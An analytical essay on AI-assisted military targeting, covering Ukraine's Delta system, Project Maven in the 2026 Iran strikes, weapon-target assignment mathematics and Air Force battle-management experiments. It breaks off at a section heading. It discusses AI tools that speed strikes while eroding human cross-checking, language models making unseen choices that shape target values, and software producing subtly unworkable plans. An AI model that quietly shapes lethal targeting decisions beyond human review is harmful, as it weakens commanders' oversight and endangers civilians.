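A hit needs more than the crew's word to count as verified, because hits earn points that units can exchange for funding or equipment. A team reviews thousands of hits every day, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The scheme gives crews a reason to upload their videos, which improves the records, but it also gives the people who choose targets a material incentive to strike them. The points for killing an enemy soldier rose from two to six as Russia sent more small groups forward. A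 reviewer told the BBC that capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, so the scheme can also encourage restraint when capture is possible.

More recent numbers are larger, but they count missions rather than hits. RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026) reports that by October 1, 2026, Mission Control, the Delta module for planning and recording missions, held records of more than 3 million strike missions. In September alone, users added over 1.8 million results from missions of all kinds, including reconnaissance and supply, compared with about 196,000 a month at the start of the year. Some of this ninefold rise may come from crews recording flights that they previously would have left unrecorded.

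### What the clocks measure

The best-known claim about Delta's speed is that it cut the time between detecting a Russian target and relaying the data for a strike from 72 hours to two minutes. Yurii Myronenko, the deputy defense minister for innovation, gave both figures to Business Insider in November 2025, in an article that The Lowdown Blog (2025) reposted. The figures exclude the time spent choosing a crew, launching the drone and flying to the target. The 72 hours were an upper figure ("as much as"), while the two minutes seem to be typical.

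In August 2026 a battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps gave Méheut and Konovalova a more modest comparison. He said the time from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* presented this as a figure for drone strikes, but the officer was talking about artillery. His measurement ends when the artillery fires, which makes it closer to sensor-to-shooter time than Myronenko's. But it starts with the report, after someone has noticed the enemy and decided what they were looking at, so it leaves out part of the time in which people exercise judgment.

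The two starting points are very different. Going from 72 hours to two minutes is about 2,000 times faster, while going from 20 minutes to between three and five is four to seven times faster. The 72 hours match the three days that the 8th Corps blamed on written reports and approvals, so much of that gain came from changing who decides. The officer's figures come from one battalion and probably from memory, but they at least compare the same part of the chain before and after.

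### Exercises against NATO units

At a training center in Germany, a Ukrainian element about the size of a platoon, typically a few dozen people, "stopped an armored brigade in its tracks", according to Andreasen. The Americans had far more troops and firepower, and their crews often saw parts of the fight, but the information moved through the formation too slowly for them to respond. Ukrainian scouts produced targets that strike crews could use immediately. Andreasen doesn't report losses or explain how the umpires decided which vehicles were out of action.

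An exercise in Estonia a year earlier, Hedgehog 2025, had a similar result. It involved more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. Ten Ukrainian drone specialists joined Estonian units and brought Delta with them. According to a Wall Street Journal report that CEPA summarizes, the drone teams eliminated two battalions in a day in simulated strikes, and a former Estonian drone specialist called the outcome "horrible" for the British and Estonian troops on the other side. A Ukrainian officer who took part told Méheut and Konovalova that vehicles had appeared on Delta nonstop, and he credited AI with helping to spot them so fast.

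Both exercises are good evidence that a small Ukrainian team can find and strike a conventional formation faster than the formation can react. They are weaker evidence for Delta itself, because the Ukrainians also had years of combat experience, practiced crews and permission to act without asking. A fairer test of the software would be to give Delta to an ordinary American brigade under its existing approval rules, then repeat the exercise with different rules. The accounts also mostly cover how much the drone teams hit, not how often they struck the wrong vehicle or whether the scenario included civilian vehicles that could be mistaken for targets.

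## How much faster is targeting, and what do the figures measure?

Latency is the time one target takes to pass through the kill chain, and throughput is the number of targets that pass through it in a day. The claim that Delta cut the time from 72 hours to two minutes is about latency, while the count of 13,000 targets struck in Iran measures throughput. Either can change without the other. A staff that spends three months preparing each target can still strike a thousand in one day if it started early and worked on many at once, and a drone crew that fires three minutes after seeing a truck may see only one truck all week.

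Under Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, the number of targets in preparation in a steady process equals the number finished per day multiplied by the days each one takes. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on April 8 that 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic (Department of War, *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready*, 2026). If the other 9,000 went through the ordinary air tasking cycle, staff finished about 240 a day. Planned sorties still need 72 hours of lead time (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026), so about 700 targets would have been in preparation at any moment. With 1,400 in preparation, staff could have doubled their daily output without preparing any target faster. *Beyond Targeting*, written in July 2026 after the air campaign, treats a shorter cycle as something AI could still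 deliver.

### Claims about latency

Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said on March 11 that AI tools can turn processes that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. He didn't name the processes. In a video briefing the same day, which Klare quotes, he spoke of sifting through vast amounts of data in seconds, so he may have meant searching and sorting intelligence. He almost certainly didn't mean the whole chain from detection to strike, because a missile or an aircraft usually takes minutes to arrive.

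DefenseScoop writes that Maven has cut sensor-to-shooter time from hours to "minutes or less". But the article gives no military unit, year or type of target for the comparison, and "hours" could describe an average or an unusually slow case.

The American effort to help Ukraine in 2022 produced figures for both speed and throughput. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, said it sometimes took only seconds from the Americans finding something to the Ukrainians acting to send a weapon. This excludes the time spent finding the target, and "sometimes" limits the figure to the quickest cases. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of her book, reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to share 70 targets with Ukraine on some days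 and 267 on its busiest day. Ukrainian forces didn't necessarily strike all of them.

These claims come from people who use the software or from reporters who cover it, and none came with a set of recorded times.

### Tenfold and fivefold

The largest claims about AI's contribution come from an anonymous official at the imagery agency NGA, whom Manson quotes in her book. According to CSIS, the official said that computer vision had increased "targeting speed" tenfold and that language models had increased it another fivefold. If "speed" means latency, a target that once took ten hours would take one hour with computer vision and 12 minutes with both.

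However, Manson seems to mean throughput. According to GZERO Media (2026), she says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, which is the same fivefold increase. The earlier tenfold increase would then have started from about 100 a day, which matches CSIS's description of 1,000 targets in 24 hours as ten times what was possible before Maven.

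The baseline of 100 is doubtful. CSIS also reports that a small Army cell using Maven matched the performance of the far larger American cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. So a large enough staff could apparently reach that level without Maven, and much of the gain may be in output per person. It is also unclear whether "processing" a target means checking it, ranking it or only placing it on a list. The official worked for the agency that produced Maven's computer-vision models. Neither CSIS nor GZERO Media describes how the gains were measured.

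US forces averaged about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran. That is 7 percent of a capacity of 5,000, whatever that figure measures, so something other than the software's speed limited them.

### How much of the Iran campaign was AI?

The United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. CENTCOM published running totals of targets struck in fact sheets, including *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). Two more of its early counts appear in Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* and Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. Dividing the increase between counts by the number of days between them gives a rough daily rate.

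| Time since the start | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| About 100 hours | close to 2,000 | 320 |
| 10 days | more than 5,000 | 510 |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | 330 |
| 29 days | more than 11,000 | 310 |
| 38 days | more than 13,000 | 220 |

The totals are rounded, so the averages could be off by a good deal, but the first day clearly stands out. US forces were still able to increase the pace later. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said they carried out more than 800 strikes on the last night before the ceasefire, although several strikes can hit one target.

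One would expect an early peak from a target list prepared in advance. Caine told reporters on March 2 that the attack was the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of planning against "this particular target set", according to the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. The targets included headquarters, missile sites and air defenses, many of which analysts could study long before the war. In the 30 days before the attack, the military also moved hundreds of fighters and dozens of refueling tankers into position. More than 100 aircraft took off in the first wave, while ships fired Tomahawk cruise missiles and ground units fired long-range weapons.

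Firepower probably limited the pace of strikes in the later days as well. By day 29, CENTCOM had counted more than 11,000 targets and more than 11,000 combat flights, or about one target per flight. The ratio is crude because missiles launched from ships and the ground also hit targets, and some flights may not have dropped bombs. But it suggests that striking twice as many targets would have taken many more aircraft and munitions, however quickly Maven could find them.

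AI could still have played a large role. CENTCOM was already using Maven in 2024, so staff could have built much of the advance list with it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the platform as searching databases for potential targets both before and during a conflict. The 4,000 dynamic targets, about 105 a day, by Caine's definition appeared when aircraft were already in the air. Staff couldn't have scheduled those strikes, and software that finds objects and recommends weapons should help most with them. Most plausibly, planning and firepower produced the first day's total, while the software mattered more for the dynamic targets and for keeping up several hundred strikes a day with the staff available.

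The Department of Defense has released little evidence of how much faster targeting has become. It declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from Iran but did provide usage figures, reported in *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026). Classified use of Maven rose 89 percent from one month to the next. Peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, rose about 45-fold, to some 20 billion. Spread over 340 targets, that would be almost 60 million tokens per target, so much of this use probably had little to do with choosing what to strike. The figures measure how heavily people used the software, not how many targets it found or how much time it saved. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson herself said of the first day's thousand targets that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI".

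### When approval becomes the slow step

The times below are invented. They show how long a staff might take to strike one dynamic target before and after it adopts software that finds objects, gathers the evidence for validation and recommends a weapon.

| Step | Before (minutes) | After (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 60 | 1 |
| Validation | 20 | 2 |
| Choice of weapon | 30 | 1 |
| Approval | 10 | 10 |
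| Flight of the weapon | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 130 | 24 |

The whole process is now 5.4 times as fast, but counting only some of its steps gives different figures that are also accurate. An official who measures up to the moment the weapon is fired, as the definition of sensor-to-shooter time requires, would compare 120 minutes with 14 and report that the process is almost nine times as fast. A company that counts only the time from detection to the choice of weapon would compare 50 minutes with three and advertise that it is 17 times as fast.

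Approval takes ten minutes in both columns, but its share of the total rises from 8 percent to 42 percent. The officer works exactly as before and has become a main cause of delay. Better software can't do much about this. The three steps that it speeds up now take four minutes together, so making them another five times faster would save about three minutes, while halving the time for approval would save five. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law:

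overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the software affects, and s is how many times faster it makes that part. In the example, p is 110/130, or about 0.85, and s is 27.5, which gives the gain of 5.4. If the software took no time at all, the gain would still be only 6.5. Likewise, the NGA official's gains of ten and five multiply to fifty only if they apply to the same work, and even then only for that part of the chain.

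Approval can also limit throughput. An officer who takes ten minutes per target can approve six an hour. If the software helps analysts nominate ten an hour, the queue grows by four an hour. After six hours it holds 24 targets, and a newly nominated target will wait four hours for approval. The truck will probably have left by then, and the chain will be slower than it was before analysts had the software.

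A commander can respond by assigning more approving officers, letting more junior officers approve, settling more questions in advance, or having each officer spend less time on each target. It's hard to know from outside which happened in Iran. At ten minutes each, 1,000 approvals take about 167 hours, or seven officers working for 24 hours, which a large headquarters could presumably manage if enough people had the authority. For planned targets, officers could have done much of the approval weeks earlier. A high daily total therefore doesn't prove that anyone rushed. But a staff under orders to get faster may cut the time for checking a target as well as the time spent waiting for a signature.

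Political leaders can speed up strike approval without new software. Hegseth said on March 2 that US forces were fighting with "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement". If that gave commanders more freedom to approve strikes than in earlier wars, it will also have increased the pace of strikes, as delegated authority did in Ukraine.

Manson told Hendrix that the people developing Maven had identified six points in their decision process at which a person was involved. Her reporting in 2023 and 2024 indicated that computers were replacing people at three of them, and that at one the person's role was becoming supervisory. People still made the final decision to strike. According to GZERO Media, she thinks AI has sped up the steps before a strike is authorized, and that this is quietly eroding the ability to cross-check. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described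 agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer seems to be describing validation rather than the final order, so whoever approves the strike may be relying on checks that have become very quick. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* concludes that the degree of human oversight of AI functions in Iran remains unclear. Manson said the military would have to share how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target for anyone to judge whether the vetting was adequate.

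### Have faster strikes brought better results?

The British Army is developing Asgard, a network that connects sensors, AI and long-range weapons. It quotes its head, General Sir Roly Walker, as saying of the network, "What took hours, now takes minutes." This is another latency claim without a stated start or end point. The UK government's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'* places the project within a plan for a tenfold increase in lethality over ten years. The army aims to double its lethality by 2027 and triple it by 2030, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Even if it reaches these goals, it may not be able to tell how much of the increase came from faster targeting, because the plan also relies on more firepower and better surveillance.

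British troops tried Asgard in May 2025 at Hedgehog, the exercise in Estonia where drone teams using Delta eliminated two battalions in a day. According to Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD; the British Army's path to doubling lethality*, Britain's 4th Light Brigade was closely integrated into the Estonian division for the exercise. It is unclear whether the units that the drone teams hit had Asgard. But an army gains less from cutting its targeting time from hours to minutes if its opponent has already done so.

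The best argument that speed helped in Iran is that Iran fired fewer missiles as the war went on. By the tenth day, Iranian ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 percent and one-way drone attacks by 83 percent, Caine said in Fox's *U.S. disrupts Iran missile, drone and naval capabilities*. Klare reports that US officials valued Maven's speed partly because it kept Iranian forces from rebuilding. In April, Caine added that the campaign had destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air defenses and sunk more than 90 percent of its regular fleet. These are one side's assessments, made during or just after the fighting. Iran may also have been saving its missiles, and a slower campaign with as many bombs might have done similar damage a few days later. But a few days' delay in hitting mobile launchers could have allowed many more attacks.

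Hegseth said on April 8 that the United States had achieved every objective. In the interview Hendrix published the next day, Manson said the country had not yet achieved what it set out to do, and recalled former defense secretary Jim Mattis's remark that targetry is no substitute for strategy. The Washington Examiner's *WATCH LIVE* (2026) reported that US forces were still enforcing a naval blockade of the Strait of Hormuz more than two weeks into the ceasefire, with live fire when necessary.

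The disagreement is partly about which objectives count. On March 2, Hegseth had listed destroying Iran's missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and preventing it from ever having nuclear weapons. A count of destroyed targets is reasonable evidence of damage to ships and factories, but very weak evidence of whether a government will give up a nuclear program or how soon it will rebuild. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official who interviewed Manson, compared the strike totals to the body counts of earlier wars, which the Pentagon had mistaken for progress. Ten times as many strikes will also produce ten times as many mistakes if the share of mistaken strikes stays the same. The first day's targets included a school in Minab.

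Defenders of faster targeting can reply that a poor strategy isn't the software's fault, and that a slower chain would have served the same strategy while letting more Iranian missiles through. This is a good argument for speed against a launcher that is about to fire, but a much weaker one for a factory or headquarters that will still be there next week, since taking another day to check the target would do little harm.

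## Is matching weapons to targets a form of planning?

Choosing a weapon for a single target means ranking the nearby units, as Maven does. With several targets and a limited number of weapons, each choice affects the others, because a missile fired at a launcher can't also be used against a headquarters. Mathematicians call this the weapon-target assignment problem and have studied it since the 1950s. A program that solves it comes closer to deciding what a force will strike than any other narrow component a targeting platform might have.

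### The formula

Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, treated the task as a relative of a more familiar one, assigning people to jobs. Weapons sometimes miss, however, so the calculation has to work with chances, and it may be worth sending several weapons to one target. In the form that researchers now use, the aim is to

minimize Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here i runs over the targets and j over the weapons. Vᵢ is the value of target i, meaning how much it matters to destroy it. The chance that weapon j destroys target i is pᵢⱼ. The decision is xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if weapon j goes to target i and 0 otherwise. Σ adds over all the targets, and Π multiplies over all the weapons. In the basic version, every weapon goes to exactly one target.

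If a weapon has a chance p of destroying a target, the target survives it with a chance of 1 − p. The chance of surviving several weapons is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so two weapons with values of p of 0.9 and 0.7 leave the target a chance of 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. Multiplying this by the target's value gives the value expected to survive, and the formula adds up these expected values across all targets. The second weapon adds much less than the first, which makes the problem harder than assigning people to jobs. Multiplying the chances also assumes that the weapons fail independently, which is false if both crews have the same wrong coordinates.

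### Two weapons and two targets

Suppose the first target is worth 10 and the second 8. Weapon A has a 0.9 chance of destroying the first and a 0.8 chance of destroying the second. Weapon B's chances are 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to use both weapons.

| Assignment | Value surviving |
|---|---|
| A on the first target, B on the second | 1.0 + 6.4 = 7.4 |
| B on the first target, A on the second | 3.0 + 1.6 = 4.6 |
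| Both on the first target | 0.3 + 8.0 = 8.3 |
| Both on the second target | 10.0 + 1.3 = 11.3 |

A greedy method assigns the most valuable shot first. It assigns weapon A to the first target because that removes 9 points, more than any other single shot. It then assigns weapon B to the second target, where B removes 1.6 points, because a second shot at the first target would remove only 0.7. This leaves 7.4 points remaining.

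The best assignment swaps the weapons and leaves 4.6. Weapon B does tolerably well against the first target but is nearly useless against the second, so it's better to save weapon A for the second. An officer who saw only the line for weapon A might reasonably ask why the best weapon was going to the lesser target. The choice depends on what weapon B can do, so nothing about that target alone would explain it.

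### How programs solve it

Twenty weapons can be assigned to twenty targets in 20²⁰ ways, or about 10²⁶, which is too many for a program to try. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that matching weapons to targets is NP-complete. No known method solves every large case of such a problem quickly, and a method that did could also be used to solve many other hard problems quickly.

That result concerns the worst cases, and practical cases have become much easier to solve. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues write in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) that a program working on the original formula needs at least several tens of minutes to assign 200 weapons to 200 targets. Newer exact methods use patterns. A pattern is one possible set of weapons for one target, and the target's surviving value under that pattern is a fixed number that the program can calculate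 in advance. The program starts with a few patterns, picks the best combination, and adds more patterns as long as they could improve the total. Pytlak and colleagues used one such method, by Bertsimas and colleagues, to solve a 200-by-200 problem in about a tenth of a second on a desktop computer.

Other methods look for a good answer, not necessarily the best one. Greedy programs are fast, and they find the best answer if all the weapons are identical. But in the example above, a program that starts from the greedy result and moves one weapon at a time gets stuck, because either move alone makes the result worse. Genetic algorithms and simulated annealing get around this by trying random changes, including some that make the result worse at first.

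Vehicles carrying weapons may not be able to communicate with a central computer. In *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), each vehicle calculates how much its own weapons could reduce the total value of the surviving targets, and bids for targets based on that amount. The vehicles share their bids with their neighbors, settle conflicts and repeat the process.

Researchers have also tried learned methods. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) used a large language model to assign interceptors in a simulation of missile defense. The model received the positions, speeds and priorities of everything in the scene and returned a list matching interceptors to threats. Autenrieb and Ostermann wanted to avoid weights that engineers set by hand, which they consider brittle because weights that suit one scenario may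 not suit the next. They report more consistent assignments. But an officer could see from the hand-set weights how the program traded distance against priority, and the language model provides no comparable numbers to question.

### Values as earlier decisions

Suppose someone raises the first target's value from 10 to 30 and changes nothing else. Swapping the weapons, previously the best choice, now leaves 10.6 points. The new best choice is to put both weapons on the first target, which leaves 8.9. Nobody attacks the second target, even though it was previously assigned the best weapon. Whoever set the values determined this outcome before any operator saw a recommendation.

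For any value of the first target from about 0.5 to 23.7, the optimal assignment sends B to the first target and A to the second. Above 23.7, it sends both to the first. Even a large error in the value therefore has no effect unless it crosses a threshold, and a small error that crosses one can redirect a bomb. Whoever entered the value probably didn't know where the thresholds were, because they depend on which weapons are available that day.

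Mathematicians have mostly taken the values of targets as given. *On Optimum Target Assignments*, a note from 1959, offers a method for cases in which the values of individual targets are "assumed known". That assumption is reasonable in mathematics, but a military staff has to determine the values. A commander may say only that launchers matter more than depots. Values of 10 and 8 fit that ranking, and so do values of 30 and 8, yet they lead to different strikes. The person who turns the ranking into numbers may be a developer or a junior officer who sees the task as configuring software.

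In the design by Mammadov and colleagues, the only information about a target that all the vehicles share is its identification number and value. A crew would know that headquarters rated the target at 30, but not why.

Much of this research concerns air defense, where the targets are incoming missiles and aircraft. Few people would object to shooting down a missile on its way to a city, and the value the formula assigns to it can be based on what it threatens. When the same formula is used for attacks on the ground, a target's value expresses a judgment about what deserves to be attacked, and that judgment can be wrong in many more ways.

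### Harm that the formula leaves out

Anything missing from the formula has no effect on the result. Suppose weapon A is a large bomb and the second target is next to a clinic. The optimal assignment still pairs A with that target, and its value is still 4.6.

The formula used by Mammadov and colleagues includes only the surviving value of the targets and the cost of the weapons used, so it doesn't measure collateral damage, although their introduction says that advanced assignment algorithms minimize it. Using fewer or better-aimed weapons may well harm fewer people, but the formula counts the same cost for a weapon whether it lands near a school or in a field.

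Developers could add civilian harm as a penalty. In the example, a penalty of more than 2.8 points (7.4 minus 4.6) on using A against the second target would make the greedy assignment the best one. But someone would have to decide how many points of target value a patient in the clinic is worth, which most people would rightly find repugnant. Developers could instead forbid the pairing, as a no-strike list does for a building. That avoids assigning a value to lives, but it only works if somebody has identified the clinic and entered the restriction before the program runs.

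The basic formula also has no option to hold fire, because it must assign every weapon to a target. Pytlak and colleagues point out that, for economic reasons, nobody fires everything they have. The version by Mammadov and colleagues leaves a weapon unused when it costs more than the target value it would remove. Neither version includes a good officer's other reasons to hold fire, such as doubt about what the target is.

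### Strikes now and strikes later

The static version of the problem covers a single round. In the dynamic version, a force can fire some weapons, see what they destroyed and use the rest later, while new targets may appear. Soldiers call the simplest form shoot-look-shoot. Suppose two weapons each have a 0.7 chance of destroying a target. Firing both at once leaves it standing 9 percent of the time. If the target stays where it is, firing one, looking, and firing the second only if the first failed gives the same result but uses 1.3 weapons on average.

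The standard way to write this down is a Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s) = min over X of [value surviving this round + E(Q(s′))]

The state s records which targets are still standing and which weapons are left. X is this round's assignment, and s′ is the state that follows. Q is the smallest total loss the force can expect from a given state onwards, and E is an average over the possible outcomes. The best shot now therefore depends on how it affects later shots.

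Suppose one missile is left. Fired now, it could remove 6.4 points from a target worth 8 that is about to drive away. Within the hour, a target worth 30 might appear, and the missile would have a 0.9 chance of destroying it, which is worth 27 points. If the chance of the second target appearing is more than about 24 percent, it is better to wait. People do this whenever they keep a reserve, and it is reasonable to call it planning in a limited sense. The program selects present actions by their expected later results, but it doesn't choose what it is trying to achieve. Somebody else supplies the values, the list of weapons and the time limit.

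Solving the equation exactly takes too much computation at any realistic size. One hundred targets, each standing or destroyed, give about 10³⁰ states. Pytlak and colleagues use a shortcut called receding horizon control. Their program works out assignments for all the remaining rounds as if the targets would stay as they are, carries out only the first round, checks what is left and calculates again. Other researchers have trained neural networks to estimate Q. According to Pytlak and colleagues, simulations with such learned estimates have needed several hours for problems of up to 60 weapons and 60 targets, so they aren't yet practical in a fight. If they become practical, a missile may be held back because of a value that was learned in training and that no commander set.

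### The Air Force's experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas to test whether software could help battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during operations. It called the series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each experiment lasted about two weeks, and companies wrote much of the software during that time.

The first DASH sprint, in April, tested tools that suggest which actions against something on the battlefield are possible, permissible and desirable. Battle managers worked through a combat scenario without the tools, then a similar one with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that their average decision time fell to a seventh, that the tools generated three times as many valid solutions, and that the machines made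 about as many errors as the people. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since everyone used the tools in the second round.

The DASH 2 experiment that summer tested software for matching weapons to targets. The Air Force calls this task "match effectors", which means finding the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Seven teams took part, six of them from industry. The software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working alone, with similar accuracy, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

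Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, was more cautious that September. The software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but he said the machine's plans weren't necessarily completely viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. Claude's example, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. He said that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans.

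The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. If the software was as accurate as people and some of its plans wouldn't have worked, then some of the people's plans wouldn't have worked either. But the software makes many more mistakes because it produces many more plans. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need 50 minutes to review one problem and almost 17 hours to review them all. A program would have to choose the few solutions that people look at, using a formula that contains value judgments.

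In DASH 3, in September 2025, teams had to produce courses of action, which are sequences of steps such as a bomber's route and the refueling, jamming and surveillance it would need. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the best software tool took less than a minute and that 97 percent of its options were viable and tactically valid, while people took around 19 minutes and only 48 percent of their options met that standard.

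This compares the best of several tools with people's typical performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, told Breaking Defense that the organizers had deliberately put the human participants under stress and outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could read them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

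The 97 percent figure also doesn't resolve Claude's worry about clouds. The simulation didn't fully include weather, so staff added it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The software may have become better at accounting for weather, or it may have had few chances to get it wrong.

Experiments have continued in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported in July that early results from a May experiment again indicated much faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-week event that ended by September, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew.

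These results are good evidence that software can match weapons to targets much faster than people can, and fair evidence that well-prepared software can do it at least as well. But "viable" means only that a plan would work, so a plan to destroy the wrong building can still be viable. DASH 2 also gave the teams targets that had already been identified, so its results can't show whether faster matching leaves people enough time to doubt a target.

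### Hidden planning, or only arithmetic?

For the static problem, there are good reasons to think that an assignment program only does arithmetic on human priorities. People can set the value of every target and look up every hit chance in test data. An exact solver then finds the assignment with the best total for those numbers, and anyone can check a small case by hand. If a commander changes the values, the solver recalculates the assignments to match. Staffs also made such trade-offs long before they had solvers. An officer who sent the only heavy bomb to a headquarters and a light one to a depot had in effect given each target a value, but left no number for a colleague to dispute.

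The objection is that no person chose the combination of weapons and targets. An officer who approves "weapon A against the second target" approves one line of a plan, and the reasons for that line depend on the other lines. Refusing a line can also change the others. Suppose the officer removes the second target because families live nearby. A program that must use both weapons will now send A and B to the first target. People near the first target then face a second weapon because the officer tried to spare people elsewhere. If the program recalculates automatically, the officer may never notice.

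Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programs, has argued for keeping AI's uses narrow at first so that people can still sense what the results should look like. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes him on a "sweet point" between a problem's complexity and people's ability to connect inputs with outputs. This is sensible, but weapon-target assignment is already a very narrow task, and its best answer looks odd even with two weapons and two targets. With 200 of each, an officer's intuition can catch the choice of an infrared weapon under cloud cover, but probably not a value of 30 that should have been 10.

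The arithmetic view is right only to the extent that people chose the numbers and understood their effects. It is weaker for a dynamic program that holds back a missile because of a forecast, and weaker still when the forecast or the trade-offs come from a trained model. Software that produces courses of action like those in DASH 3 is planning, and the Air Force doesn't deny it. In the static case, people do most of the planning, but they do much of it before the operation. The person who turned a ranking into 30 and 8 made a targeting decision, perhaps without realizing it, and the officer who receives the recommendation may have no practical way to revisit that decision.

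## What have large language models added since 2024?

A large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text, answers questions written in ordinary English. Staff can therefore use it for jobs that no programmer planned for, unlike a weapon-assignment program, which needs numbers, or a detector, which needs images of objects it has learned to recognize. An officer looking at the truck beside the wood could ask whether anyone had seen a similar vehicle there in the past month, and read a paragraph that draws on drone detections, patrol reports and intercepted messages.

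The model doesn't get this information from its training. In a typical design, the platform gives it tools, such as a search of the target database and a program that ranks weapons. The model turns the question into a search, and the platform runs it and returns the results. The model then searches again or writes its answer. It therefore makes choices that a person would have made with older software, such as how far back to look and which of two hundred results to mention. A user who switches off a map layer knows that the layer exists. But if the model looks back only thirty days, and a patrol learned six weeks ago that a farmers' cooperative owns the truck, the officer will read a sensible paragraph without knowing that anything is missing.

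### Maven's language tools

Maven uses language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, software that connects them to the military's data. Most of what outsiders know about the individual tools comes from unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, and the evidence for other functions is weaker.

| Function | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Analyzing documents that users upload (Maven Threads) | Palantir's documentation |
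| Assistants with access to an organization's information and tools (Maven Agent Studio) | Palantir's documentation |
| Building new LLM functions without writing code (Maven Logic) | Palantir's documentation |
| Tracking requests to share intelligence with allies, with a library of the rules (Machine-Assisted Disclosure) | Palantir's documentation |
| Answering questions about detections from other companies' systems | Examples in a Palantir blog post, March 2026 |
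| Proposing courses of action | A 2023 demonstration of planned features, and a former official's account |
| Finding patterns over time in thousands of detections | A former official's account |
| Generating and ranking lists of targets | Press reports, which conflict |

Documentation is good evidence that a function exists, but not of how often staff use it or how well it works. The former official is Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the imagery agency NGA until 2025. He told Katrina Manson that language models can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions.

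These functions differ in how easily a person can check the result. Whether the United States may show a satellite picture to Poland depends on written rules, so an officer who doubts the model's answer can read the rule. Sharing intelligence with allies is notoriously slow, and a model that quickly finds the right paragraph would save time with little loss of human judgment. When a model writes that the enemy is preparing to withdraw, the officer has no comparable document to consult. To check the claim, the officer would have to go back through the detections, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

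Maven Logic lets staff create their own LLM functions. This would presumably allow them to build one that turns a commander's priorities into the target values an assignment program needs, which a language model could do in a second. No public source shows that anyone has built such a function in Maven. If someone did, the officer who later sees the recommended weapon would have no reason to suspect that a language model had produced the target values.

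### Claude in Maven and in Iran

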